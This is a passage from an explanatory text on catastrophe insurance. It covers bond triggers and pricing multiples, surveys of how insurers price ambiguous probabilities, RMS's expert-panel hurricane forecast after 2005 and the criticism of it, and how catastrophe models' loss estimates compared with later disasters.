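Most sponsors choose an indemnity trigger, which pays according to their actual losses. It accounted for 81% of the $11.3 billion that sponsors raised in the second quarter of 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). With this trigger, investors depend on how carefully the sponsor selects its policies and settles its claims, and they may wait a long time for a final figure. Another 15% of the money came from bonds with an industry-loss trigger, which pays when the combined losses of all insurers pass a threshold. Just over 3% came from bonds with a parametric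 trigger, which uses a physical measurement such as wind speed or earthquake magnitude. Investors can check the measurement themselves, and the bond can pay within weeks. The World Bank adapted this approach for its pandemic bonds, and some researchers have proposed catastrophe bonds for AI. Bonds can also use a modelled-loss trigger, for which a modelling firm enters the disaster's measured characteristics into an agreed catastrophe model and computes the loss to a fixed list of property.

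Triggers that don't use the sponsor's own losses create basis risk, the risk that the payment will not match those losses. A compact storm could ruin an insurer whose policies are all in one county while total industry losses stay below the bond's threshold. A hurricane could come ashore just outside the area that a parametric bond covers. With a modelled-loss trigger, the sponsor bears the risk of errors in the model. For example, AIR's estimate of $13 billion for Andrew would not have triggered a bond set to pay at $15 billion, although the actual loss exceeded that threshold.

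Investors usually compare prices by the multiple, which is the spread divided by the expected loss. Artemis gives an average multiple of 4.82 for the second quarter of 2023, 3.14 for the second quarter of 2025 and 2.29 for the second quarter of 2026. Multiples fell at every level of expected loss, so investors were accepting less for the same modelled risk rather than buying a different mix of bonds. Artemis also reports that in December 2025 the consultancy Lane Financial put multiples for 2026 at or below the bottom of their range over the past 25 years.

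The multiple still varies between bonds. The riskiest bond of the quarter had an expected loss of 13.09% and a spread of 26%, a multiple of 2, while some with expected losses below 1% had multiples above 10. Most bonds with spreads of up to 11% were close to the average, at about 2.3 to 2.6. At 2.45 times its expected loss, the layer above $15 billion would cost about $294 million a year. After expected losses of about $120 million, this would leave investors about 1.7% a year on the $10 billion they would have to put up. A pension fund can accept so little because a hurricane threatens only a small part of its savings and has little effect on the rest.

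### What insurers charge for doubt

These calculations treat the rate of each event as known, but an insurer often has only a range of estimates, or two models that give different rates. Economists call uncertainty about a probability "ambiguity", and several surveys have measured how insurers price it.

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. Each of 100,000 computers had a component with a 1% chance of failing, which would cost $100 to repair. In one version of the question all experts agreed on the 1%, while in another it was the best estimate but experts disagreed widely. Of the 1,165 actuaries who received the questionnaire, 463 gave valid answers, but only 14 to 22 answered each version of the warranty question (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros 1993, *Insurer Ambiguity and Market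 Failure*). When failures were independent, disagreement raised the median price of $100 of cover from about $1.05 to $2. When the components would either all fail or all survive, it raised the median price from about $1.22 to $11.11.

Fifteen actuaries explained that they had reached their answers by starting from the expected loss and adjusting it upwards. One multiplied an expected loss of $35,000 by 1.25, a number labelled "Conf factor", and asked for a premium of $43,750.

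Kunreuther and colleagues also obtained 171 questionnaires from underwriters at 43 companies. For a 1% chance that an underground storage tank would leak and cause $1 million of damage, underwriters asked for an average of $17,500 when the experts agreed and $27,000 when they did not. If the size of the loss was uncertain too, the price rose to $32,300. Such ambiguity raised the price of earthquake cover by much less, about 19%. Among 123 reinsurers, it raised prices by between 26% and 69%, depending on the risk. The reinsurer survey had a response rate of only 9%, so the researchers also interviewed reinsurers. Most said they would probably cover a risk on which experts disagreed, at a higher price, but would refuse if they suspected they lacked some important fact.

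Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, compared two kinds of ambiguity. Eighty American insurance professionals, mostly actuaries, priced cover for houses that would each produce a $100,000 claim if a flood, hurricane or fire struck. Two modelling firms either agreed on a probability of 1%, agreed only on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. When the firms agreed on 1%, the average premium was $1,281. It was 25% higher when they agreed only on the range and 30% higher when they disagreed. The difference between the range and the disagreement was too small to rule out chance, although Cabantous's earlier study of French actuaries, *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, had found some evidence that conflicting estimates raise premiums more.

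Part of the increase may come from respondents averaging the estimates. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which would raise the premium by 25% without any dislike of ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues tested for this but put the resulting expected loss at $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the correct figure, respondents added an average of $632 to the expected loss when the firms agreed, $857 for the range and $823 for the disagreement. They therefore still charged more for ambiguity, but the surcharge was smaller than the headline percentages suggest.

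All these respondents were pricing imaginary contracts with no money at stake, but actual premiums show a similar pattern. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) finds that homeowners pay more where hurricane models disagree.

### Prudence or bias

Some surcharge is justified because an error in a probability affects every policy at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 of the houses in the 2011 experiment and their losses are independent. If the probability of a loss is known to be 1%, the standard deviation of yearly claims is about $315,000. If it is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, the insurer should expect either about five claims or about 20, and the standard deviation rises to $828,000. If the insurer charges the expected loss plus 20% of the standard deviation, the premium per house rises from $1,063 to $1,416, an increase of 33%. This is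 close to the increase in the experiment, though the respondents were told to leave out the cost of capital.

The same reasoning cannot explain the warranty prices. If all the components fail together, the manufacturer faces a single gamble with a 1% chance of loss, whether the experts agree or not. Kunreuther and colleagues accept that the two prices should then be equal, yet the actuaries asked for nine times as much when the experts disagreed. The actuaries may have suspected that the best estimate was too low. Reinsurers have good reason to suspect this, because customers often know more about their own risks, and the reinsurer that underestimates a risk most will tend to offer the lowest price and win the contract. But nothing in the questionnaire suggested either problem.

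Dietz and Niehörster offer another defence of the surcharge, based on the insurer's need to survive. Their Florida calculation used 15 versions of a hurricane model, each with a different hurricane frequency. The $11.3 billion premium assumed that the insurer held capital halfway between the lowest and highest estimates of the 1-in-200-year loss. An insurer that prepared for the highest estimate would charge $13.6 billion, or 20% more, even though its expected loss was the same. This surcharge pays for a specific amount of extra capital, unlike a customary 25%. The insurer still has to choose how much weight to give the highest estimate.

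Surcharges can also accumulate. An actuary may add 25% for ambiguity and pass the result to an underwriter, who adds another 25% without knowing about the first. If a reinsurer does the same, the price almost doubles. Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders would like, because a manager whose company fails may lose a career, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries and underwriters state their adjustments separately so that the company can see whether it has charged twice for the same ambiguity.

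Dietz and Niehörster would keep a rule-of-thumb surcharge only when an insurer suspects that losses could exceed even its most pessimistic model, as the losses from Andrew exceeded most insurers' worst case.

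## Setting event frequency by expert judgement after the 2005 hurricanes

The premiums in the examples above depend on the yearly rate of each event, and hurricane modellers had usually based their rates on the average number of storms since 1900. That average is a poor guide if the climate has changed. Insurers lost over $80 billion in the hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, and many scientists believed that the Atlantic had entered a more active phase in 1995. RMS responded by replacing the long-term average in its American hurricane model with a five-year forecast based on the opinions of four scientists.

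### Four ways to set the rate

A modeller can estimate hurricane frequency in four ways, each with a different weakness: keep the long-term average, use only recent years, forecast from physical conditions such as ocean temperature, or ask experts.

The long-term average uses the most data. It is 0.66 major hurricane landfalls a year in the United States, according to *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007), in which RMS's own staff describe the forecast. A major hurricane has winds of at least 111 mph (Category 3 or above), and these storms cause most of the insured damage. That is about 70 storms in 106 years, so the rate's standard error, the typical error due to chance, is only about 0.08. But the average combines busy and quiet periods. The rate was about 0.8 a year from the 1930s to the 1960s and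 0.5 from 1970 to 1994.

Between 1995 and 2005 the rate was 0.9 major landfalls a year. This figure is more up to date, but it is based on about ten storms and has a standard error of nearly 0.3. Even if the true rate had stayed at 0.66, about one in five eleven-year periods would have ten or more major landfalls. The high figure also depended on the 2004 and 2005 seasons. From 1995 to 2003 many major hurricanes formed in the Atlantic, but no more than usual reached the American coast.

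Because hurricanes draw their energy from warm water, modellers can make a physical forecast by predicting sea surface temperatures and estimating the number of storms from them. However, Lalonde (2007), testifying to insurance regulators for AIR, called the correlation between Atlantic temperatures and American landfalls weak. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, has a clearer effect, since fewer hurricanes strike the United States in El Niño years. But forecasters cannot reliably predict it more than a season or two ahead.

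RMS chose expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or weights from specialists. Earthquake modellers already used it to weigh competing interpretations of sparse data. RMS asked about a five-year period because most insurance decisions cover five years or less, and because the effects of El Niño roughly average out over that time.

### The Bermuda panel

The panel met in Bermuda in mid-October 2005, about seven weeks after Hurricane Katrina. Its members were Jim Elsner of Florida State University, Kerry Emanuel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tom Knutson of the US government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory and Mark Saunders of University College London. RMS asked them how many hurricanes and major hurricanes to expect over the next five years in the whole Atlantic, on the American coast and in the Caribbean. It also asked how long the recent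 activity would last. The scientists brought their own analyses, and RMS supplied the storm record, a mediator and an analyst who ran calculations on request.

All four expected activity to stay high for at least another 10 to 15 years. For the Atlantic as a whole, they settled on a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on 1995–2005 and 10% on the full period since 1950. This gave about 3.9 major hurricanes a year, compared with an average of 2.7 since 1950.

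Most Atlantic hurricanes never reach the United States, so RMS estimated the landfall rate in two ways:

- **Direct judgement.** Each scientist gave probabilities that the landfall rate would exceed certain levels, including the averages for 1900–2005 and 1995–2005. RMS derived a rate from each scientist's answers and averaged the results. The average was about 0.9 major landfalls a year, some 35% above the long-term rate, and 2.1 landfalls by hurricanes of any strength.
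- **Conversion from Atlantic activity.** Since 1950, about 27% of the Atlantic's major hurricanes had struck the United States while still at that strength. Multiplying 3.9 by 27% gives about one major landfall a year.

The conversion only weakly confirms the direct judgement, though Lonfat and colleagues treat it as confirmation. It uses an estimate of Atlantic activity from the same four scientists, and the share of storms that reach the coast varies widely. Only about 10% reached it between 1995 and 2003, a share that would give 0.4 landfalls a year.

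Roger Pielke, a science policy researcher at the University of Colorado, doubted that Atlantic activity could predict landfalls at all. He found in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (2009) that the increase in storms had occurred mainly in the eastern Atlantic, far from land. He imagined a forecaster who knew exactly how many storms would form in each year from 2000 to 2008 and multiplied that number by the usual share that strike the United States. The forecaster's landfall predictions would have been more accurate than the long-term average in only five of the nine years.

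The four scientists' own estimates for major landfalls differed by less than 5%. But the ten storms since 1995 leave a standard error of about 30%, so the scientists' agreement greatly understated the uncertainty. They had all based their estimates on much the same few storms. According to the newspaper investigation *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010), they also took the same side in a scientific dispute, all believing that hurricane activity was rising and that computer models could predict the change.

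Elsner told St. John that he had expected a scholarly discussion and became uneasy when he realised RMS wanted numbers for a program that insurers used to set rates. "We were just winging it," he said. He had also wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested activity would shift north towards the Carolinas, but the facilitator said there was no time. RMS also said the panel ran out of time for regional questions. Its researchers settled them afterwards and put the largest increases on Florida's east coast and in Georgia and the Carolinas. Emanuel later came to doubt any five-year forecast of major hurricanes, while Knutson said he would give the same assessment again.

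### From storm counts to premiums

RMS held a second panel in October 2006, with three of the original four members and four new ones. RMS showed them statistical models it had developed since the first meeting. The results were within 1% or 2% of the earlier ones on most measures. RMS then confirmed that its forecast raised average annual losses by 40% in Florida, the Southeast and along the Gulf Coast, and by 25% to 30% further north, according to Claims Journal's *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (2006). Claims Journal (2007) reported that RMS kept the rates for 2008 to 2012 after a third panel.

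Average annual losses rose by a larger percentage than the number of storms because RMS had raised the frequency of the strongest hurricanes most. Losses at return periods of 50 to 100 years rose less, generally by 15% to 25%. If every hurricane became 35% more frequent, the average annual loss would rise by 35%, but the new 100-year loss would be the old 135-year loss, which is usually only somewhat larger than the old 100-year loss.

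By January 2006, at least half a dozen reinsurers were using RMS's numbers to set prices, although RMS did not release the finished model until May. A.M. Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, had already adopted the five-year view and tested whether insurers could survive two 100-year hurricanes in a row. St. John reports that the industry would have needed another $82 billion to pass. State Farm added $1.5 billion to its potential hurricane losses and bought more reinsurance from its parent company, and its Florida customers paid 47% more as a result. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) blamed the forecast for increases ranging from 25% in Maine to 50% or more along the Gulf Coast.

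The forecast was only one cause of these increases. As St. John acknowledges, Katrina would have raised Florida's premiums anyway. The $82 billion came from an RMS calculation that its new model added $55 billion to the cost of a major hurricane. A 15% to 25% increase from the new frequencies would add $55 billion only if the cost had already been between $220 billion and $370 billion, so the $55 billion probably included the effect of other changes to the model.

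RMS submitted its new rates to Florida's model review commission in 2007. In a draft report, the reviewers questioned how RMS had chosen its scientists and why there were so few, and concluded that the method failed tests of credibility and bias. RMS withdrew the submission. Its chief executive, Hemant Shah, accused Florida of suppressing a credible view of risk to keep insurance affordable.

Competitors also introduced near-term models in 2006, although AIR advised its clients to rely on its long-term one. AIR's first version used a five-year forecast of ocean temperatures and raised estimated average losses by 40%. In 2007 AIR dropped the forecast and estimated the risk in a typical year with a warm ocean, which reduced the increase to 16%. Lalonde told regulators that this version only supplemented AIR's standard model. He thought the size and duration of any increase in landfalls were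 too uncertain to include in the standard rates.

### Comparing the forecasts with the storms

Three years into the forecast period, Clark compared the near-term models with what had happened in the 2006 to 2008 hurricane seasons. She had left AIR by then and founded a consultancy. She published the comparison in Risk Management (2009), an actuarial newsletter.

| 2006–2008 | Long-term average | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Actual |
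|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic hurricanes | 17.7 | 22.0 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 19 |
| Hurricane landfalls in the United States | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Insured losses | $30bn | $37.2bn | $40.8bn | $42bn | $13.3bn |

Clark derived the forecasts of storm numbers herself by increasing the long-term averages by the same percentage as the losses. She recognised that this overstates the numbers, because the firms expected stronger storms as well as more of them. RMS's forecast of 2.1 landfalls a year implies 6.3 over three years, not 7.2.

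Three years of low losses would be unsurprising under either rate, so the comparison of losses is also a weaker criticism than it seems. Pielke estimates that American hurricanes have caused an average of $11.3 billion in damage a year since 1900, adjusted for growth in population and wealth, but only $1.2 billion in the median year.

Robert Muir-Wood, RMS's chief researcher, made a similar argument after the quiet seasons of 2006 and 2007. In a reply published in Pielke's *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation* (2007), he wrote that two years without hurricane losses proved nothing, especially after the two worst years on record. He was right, but his other arguments were weaker. He noted that losses over the previous five years had been well above average, but that included 2004 and 2005, before the forecast began. He also found it interesting that three panels had given nearly the same result,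 although the first two shared three members.

Muir-Wood added that RMS's near-term model did not always give higher losses than rival models based on the long-term average. Figures that RMS (2007) presented to regulators support him. For a uniform set of Florida property, RMS's near-term estimate was initially 20% below ARA's and 34% below the Florida public model's, but after corrections ARA's estimate fell below RMS's. Catastrophe models also differ in their wind fields and vulnerability functions, so one cannot judge from this ranking whether RMS had the right storm frequency. Pielke asked whether RMS still stood by its forecast that losses in 2006–2010 would be 40% above average.

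By November 2009 the forecast was unlikely to beat the historical average. Pielke (2009), in *Evaluation of RMS Hurricane Damage Forecast 2006-2010*, calculated that it could do so over the full five years only if insured losses in 2010 reached $23 billion. Losses on that scale had occurred in 7 of the previous 110 years. No hurricane struck the United States in 2010. RMS maintained that one five-year lull did not disprove its results.

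The number of major hurricanes is a cleaner test than losses. St. John counts four hurricane landfalls in the United States in 2006–2010, and Pielke's data show that all four came in 2007 and 2008 and none was major. RMS's rate of 0.9 a year implied 4.5 major landfalls in five years, so the probability of none was exp(−4.5), or 1.1%. The old rate of 0.66 implied 3.3, so the probability of none was exp(−3.3), or 3.7%.

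The lull was therefore unlikely under both rates, and it favoured the old one by only about 3.3 to 1. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 2006 should have ended 2010 about 77% confident in the old one. Someone who started 80% confident in RMS's rate should still have been about 55% confident in it. Including the four weaker hurricanes raises the ratio in favour of the old rate to about 4 to 1.

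Pielke argued that it would take decades to tell whether such forecasts had any skill, and the arithmetic supports him. If the true rate were 0.66 a year, each year of data would on average raise the odds against a rate of 0.9 by less than 4%, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 85 years.

### The record through 2026

No major hurricane struck the United States again until Harvey in August 2017. By the end of 2016, the evidence since 2006 favoured the old rate by 14 to 1. Then ten major hurricanes came ashore in eight seasons: Harvey, Irma, Michael, Laura, Zeta, Ida, Ian, Idalia, Helene and Milton. That was 1.25 a year, well above even RMS's figure, and it reduced the odds to about 4 to 1. NOAA's *2025 Atlantic Season Summary* reports that no hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025. The only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, Isaias, had weakened to Category 2 when it reached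 Florida on 9 October, according to WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* (2026).

Ten major hurricanes made landfall in the 21 seasons from 2006 to 2026, or 0.48 a year. The old rate implied about 14 and the new one about 19, so the odds now favour the old rate by about 7 to 1. But RMS never forecast 0.9 a year for so long a period, and it revised its figure several times. The long quiet spell and the burst that followed also suggest that the rate may vary over time, as RMS had argued, even if nobody could predict how.

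RMS still publishes a five-year forecast, but by 2010 it had stopped using panels to produce it. The forecast for 2021–2025, which Waters describes in *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21*, combines 13 statistical models, each weighted by how well it would have predicted past landfalls. This forecast was higher than the previous version's in every Atlantic region. RMS makes it the default, but clients can choose long-term rates, which some states require. Waters calls RMS the only modelling firm to offer such a rolling forecast.

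Five major hurricanes struck the United States in 2021–2025, or one a year. This is weak evidence for an elevated rate, because even at the long-term rate of 0.66 a year, about one five-year period in four would bring at least five.

Someone who tests enough models on past storms will find one that fits by chance. For example, Pielke found a correlation of 0.33 between the number of goals in the English FA Cup final and hurricane damage later that year. He also examined 20 models that RMS researchers had published, whose forecasts ranged from 8% below the historical average to 43% above it. With a range that wide, at least one model was almost certain to be more accurate than the average, and nobody could know whether that was skill or luck. Pielke recommended that insurers start from the historical average and state any departure from it separately, so that others can see how much of a price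 depends on judgement.

### Better ways to use experts

RMS's last panel, in October 2008, shows how the material given to experts can determine their result. RMS gave seven scientists 39 statistical models to rank. Tony O'Hagan, a British statistician who specialised in eliciting expert judgement, gave each scientist 30 tiddlywinks to divide among the models. The resulting average was 0.8 major landfalls a year instead of 0.9, which removed about 40% of the increase over the long-term rate. Many underwriters disregarded the reduction, although they had quickly adopted the original increase.

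Pielke, who served on this panel, later assigned the weights with a random number generator and got almost the same answer. A weighted average must lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, and it will usually be near the middle unless the experts put most of their weight on a few extreme models. RMS therefore largely determined the answer when it chose the 39 models. Pielke thought the set was biased upwards, and Judith Curry, another panel member, had no confidence in any of the models. RMS said that the scientists could have kept the long-term average, but Pielke remembers being strongly encouraged not to.

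A better procedure would let experts bring their own models or build estimates independently before they meet. Someone outside the modelling firm would choose experts from more than one side of the scientific dispute and tell them how insurers would use their answers. RMS deliberately did not tell the first panel how its storm rates would affect losses. This may have kept financial considerations out of the discussion, but it also left Elsner unaware of what he was contributing to.

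Even a well-chosen panel may include overconfident experts. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that measures overconfidence before combining the experts' answers. The experts first answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a median, a low value that the truth should fall below only 5% of the time, and a high value that it should exceed only 5% of the time.

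The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Informativeness measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organiser can give zero weight to experts whose accuracy is too low.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The true value falls outside Anna's range twice, once on each side, and the other eight values split evenly around her median. A well-calibrated expert would miss about once on average. Anna's accuracy score is 0.83, while Ben, who misses six times, three on each side, scores 0.0018. Even if Ben's narrower ranges give him twice Anna's score for informativeness, she receives about 230 times his weight, whereas a simple average would weight them equally.

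Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies that had used the method since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices. Of the 516 experts, 383 answered the calibration questions badly enough to fail a standard statistical test of calibration, but most panels had at least one or two experts who passed.

Cooke and colleagues tested the weights by calculating them from about 80% of the calibration questions in each study and scoring the combined answers on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The improvement came from narrower ranges, while average statistical accuracy was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. This is a drawback for an insurer, which may lose more from a range that is too narrow than from one that is too wide.

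In another test, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is good evidence that some experts are better calibrated than others, although it comes from researchers who developed and promote the method. Critics have questioned whether performance weights are superior, and individual weights can be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets, seven experts' weights varied between zero and 100% depending on which calibration questions the researchers used.

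A hurricane panel could use calibration questions about storm counts in other oceans or in the coming season. Good answers would show which experts knew the limits of their knowledge, though they would not prove that anyone could forecast five years of American landfalls. Such experts might well have given RMS a range of 0.5 to 1.1 major landfalls a year instead of a single figure of 0.9.

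## Testing the models against later disasters

Twenty-one hurricane seasons have provided little evidence for which of two estimates of how often major hurricanes strike the United States is more accurate. Other parts of a catastrophe model are easier to check, because every large disaster produces an actual loss to compare with the modelled one. There are three tests: whether the event set contained anything like the disaster, whether the model gave the right loss once the disaster had happened, and whether the stated yearly rate was right. A model can pass one test and fail another. In 2011 an earthquake off Japan was stronger than the models had allowed for there, yet one firm's estimate of the cost, made two days later, was roughly right.

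The estimates that modelling firms publish after a disaster are an imperfect test, and they test only the loss. Fulcher, Archer-Lock and colleagues (2006) describe the procedure for hurricanes in *Report of the Catastrophe Modelling Working Party*. About a day before landfall, the firms name the simulated storms that most resemble the real one. A few days after landfall, they issue a map of wind speeds, which insurers run against their own lists of property. Guy Carpenter notes in *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?* (2019) that measurements in the first week or two are sparse and often conflict. For six months after Hurricane Michael in 2018, the official landfall wind speed was 155 mph. The National Hurricane Center then raised it to 160 mph, which made Michael a Category 5 storm. An estimate can therefore be wrong because of inaccurate wind speeds, even if the firm's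 vulnerability functions are sound.

The table compares firms' first estimates of insured losses with later figures. The Katrina estimates appeared in PropertyCasualty360's *Guy Carpenter Summarizes Hurricane Katrina* (2005), and Canadian Underwriter's *Katrina damage estimates range from $9 to $26 billion* (2005) dates them to the day of landfall. KCC is Karen Clark & Co., Karen Clark's current firm.

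| Disaster | First estimates | Date of estimates | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew | AIR $13bn | August 1992 | $15.5bn |
| Hurricane Katrina | EQECAT $9–16bn, RMS $10–25bn, AIR $12–26bn | 29 August 2005 | $40–46bn |
| Christchurch earthquake | AIR $3.5–8bn | February 2011 | about $15bn |
| Tohoku earthquake | AIR $15–35bn, without the tsunami | 13 March 2011 | $35–40bn |
| Thai floods | no widely used model | – | $12–16bn |
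| Hurricane Ian | Verisk $42–57bn, KCC $63bn, RMS $53–74bn | autumn 2022 | $50–65bn |
| Los Angeles fires | KCC $28bn, Verisk $28–35bn | January 2025 | $34–46bn |

### Northridge and the slow count of losses

The Northridge earthquake, which struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994, is not in the table because the best-known early figures came from surveys of insurers, not from catastrophe models. Property Claim Services first put the insured loss at $2.5 billion. It raised this to $4.5 billion in April, $7.2 billion in August and $9 billion in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Quake Loss Estimate Rises 25% to $9 Billion* (1994). The National Academies give a final figure of $12.5 billion, which a survey confirmed only in 1996.

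Homeowners kept finding damage, and repair costs exceeded the deductible more often. Suppose a $200,000 house has a 10% deductible, or $20,000, and the first inspection finds $25,000 of damage, so the insurer expects to pay $5,000. If the repairs cost 40% more, or $35,000, the insurer pays $15,000, three times what it expected. Many owners whose damage had first seemed to be below the deductible also filed claims. The number of claims rose from an expected 230,000 to about 350,000. According to AIR Worldwide, the claims cost more in total than all the earthquake premiums that Californian insurers had collected in the previous 80 years.

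Fulcher and colleagues call the modelled estimates for the Northridge earthquake inaccurate too. The modelling firms recalibrated their earthquake models to the claims. They first removed the effect of higher repair prices after the earthquake, then added it back as a separate adjustment.

Even final loss figures can be disputed. Insurance Journal's *10th Anniversary of Northridge Earthquake Remembered* (2004) reports that an industry federation put the earthquake's losses at over $15.3 billion. For Windstorm Éowyn, which struck Ireland in January 2025, Verisk cites two figures from a year later, €661 million and €765 million. These differ by 16%, so nobody can judge a model's accuracy for that storm more precisely than that.

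### Hurricane Katrina

Several Florida insurers compared their claims from the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 with their models' estimates for the same storms. St. John (2010), in *Insurers' computer models deeply flawed*, found the results in regulatory filings. United Property & Casualty's model estimated twice the actual loss for Charley and three times the loss for Jeanne, but came close for Frances and Katrina. Tower Hill's model was about right for only one storm and estimated twice the actual losses for three others. Homesite's underestimated losses from four of five storms, by as much as 60%. Such errors partly cancel when many insurers' losses are added together, so a model can be much more accurate for the whole industry than for a single insurer.

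For Katrina, however, even some industry totals were far too low. On 2 September 2005, four days after landfall, RMS raised its estimate to between $20 billion and $35 billion, excluding the flood in New Orleans. A week later it added $15 billion to $25 billion for the flood, for a total of $40 billion to $60 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Flood Adds $15-$25B in Hurricane Katrina Insured Losses* (2005). AIR Worldwide (2005) issued its final estimate of $26.1 billion on 28 September, after its engineers had surveyed the damage and analysed the flood. Hirji (2012), in *Risky business*, puts the insured loss at $46 billion, and AIR's final estimate was 35% below even the lower figure of $40 billion.

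The models failed for several reasons when Hurricane Katrina struck. They had overestimated the strength of the levees and did not fully account for storm surge, according to Naik's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025). One failure also led to another, as when the pumps that should have drained New Orleans stopped because the electricity had failed and the operators had left. Flood exclusions did not settle who would pay, because Mississippi's attorney general asked the courts to make insurers cover the water damage anyway. The last step of a catastrophe model, which applies the contract terms, assumes that insurers can enforce them.

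Insurers had also entered poor data. AIR found that some had understated or overstated the values of commercial buildings by as much as 90%, and many had left out the construction type or height. Floating casinos in Biloxi, Mississippi, appeared in the data as concrete buildings on land. Fulcher and colleagues report a consensus that insured values were on average about 25% below replacement cost.

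Repair prices then rose. Modellers call this demand surge, which happens when many owners compete for the same builders and materials after a large disaster. Verisk estimates that labour shortages and delays usually increase losses by 20% to 30% or more.

Together, these two ordinary errors can have a large effect. If an insurer records values 25% too low and repair prices rise by 25%, the actual loss is 1.67 times the modelled loss (1 ÷ 0.75 × 1.25). An insurer facing $100 million of claims would have expected $60 million, even if the model had calculated the wind and the damage correctly. This applies to insurers' own calculations. The modelling firms used their own databases for industry totals, so their errors came more from the levees, the surge and the repair prices.

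RMS and AIR both revised their models in 2006. Cleary (2006), in *Catastrophe Modeling*, a presentation for Guy Carpenter, reports that RMS's new version raised average annual losses by 75% for personal policies and 120% for commercial ones. Higher storm rates alone raised losses by about 40% in the Southeast. If their effect was the same everywhere, RMS's other changes raised losses by about 25% for personal policies and 57% for commercial ones. AIR's changes to its vulnerability functions raised losses by only 6% and 14%, so the two firms had reached different conclusions from the same storms.

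RMS's version also added losses for "Super Cats", disasters that set off further ones, in eight cities including Miami and Tampa. It allowed for fraudulent claims, overcharging by contractors and political pressure on insurers. St. John reports that the Super Cat addition could more than double a commercial insurer's modelled hurricane losses. Clark thought the new additions were "too blunt". One of Florida's reviewers objected that RMS had added hotel costs for displaced families to every policy, including those on holiday homes, whose owners do not claim such costs.

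### The earthquakes and floods of 2011

In September 2010 an earthquake struck west of Christchurch, New Zealand. A smaller one the following February did far more damage because it was shallow and beneath the city, on a previously unknown fault. The shaking also caused liquefaction, in which wet, sandy soil temporarily behaves like a liquid and buildings sink or tilt. According to RMS's *The lessons from “last year’s” catastrophes*, severe liquefaction could cost more than the shaking, and modellers would have to model it separately from then on. Modellers can allow for unknown faults by including some earthquakes at random locations, but this does not account for liquefaction damage.

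Guy Carpenter cites the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011 as an example of models not extrapolating far enough to extreme events. The models therefore failed the event-set test, and an insurer's exceedance curve in February 2011 would not have included such an earthquake. Two days after the disaster, the upper end of AIR's estimate was nevertheless close to the eventual loss, even without the tsunami, because engineers could calculate the effects of a magnitude 9 earthquake once they knew one had happened. A correct estimate at that stage helps an insurer find cash for claims, but it comes too late to help it decide how much cover to sell. *Accounting for Non-Modeled Sources of Loss* (Insurance Journal, 2013) reports that a team of 20 AIR scientists and engineers was still rebuilding the firm's Japanese model two years later.

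That autumn, floods in Thailand submerged industrial estates north of Bangkok for weeks. No widely used catastrophe model covered Thai floods, so insurers had no exceedance curve. Many of the factories made car parts and computer disk drives, and companies in other countries had to stop production when their supplies ran out. Some of these companies had contingent business interruption cover, which pays for income lost because a supplier's or customer's premises are damaged. Insurers had sold this cover for years without knowing how much of it depended on the same few industrial estates. The modelling industry had known that its models omitted such losses, since Cleary's May 2006 list of losses outside the models included contingent business interruption, inland flooding, looting and power failures.

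### Hurricane Ian and the Los Angeles fires

Hurricane Ian struck south-west Florida on 28 September 2022, and the loss fell within or near the ranges that firms published over the next ten days. The top of the highest range was still 76% above the bottom of the lowest. Florida accounted for less than a tenth of American home insurance claims at the time, but more than three-quarters of the lawsuits over them. The firms had to decide how much to add for litigation, which depends more on courts and legislation than on wind.

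In January 2025 the Palisades and Eaton fires burned thousands of homes in and around Los Angeles. Verisk later estimated that they caused $53 billion to $65 billion of damage and that insurers covered 65% to 70% of it. This implies an insured loss of about $34 billion to $46 billion, so the top of Verisk's first range only just reached the low end of the implied loss. Rebuilding costs will keep affecting the total until insurers settle the last claims.

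Verisk states that the January 2025 fires "fell within the modeled range". This is some evidence for the event set, since the Tohoku earthquake fell outside the range modelled for it. But Verisk's catalogue covers 100,000 simulated years, so almost any loss would fall within its range. The return period that the model gave for such fires before they happened would be more useful.

### Which losses the models get right

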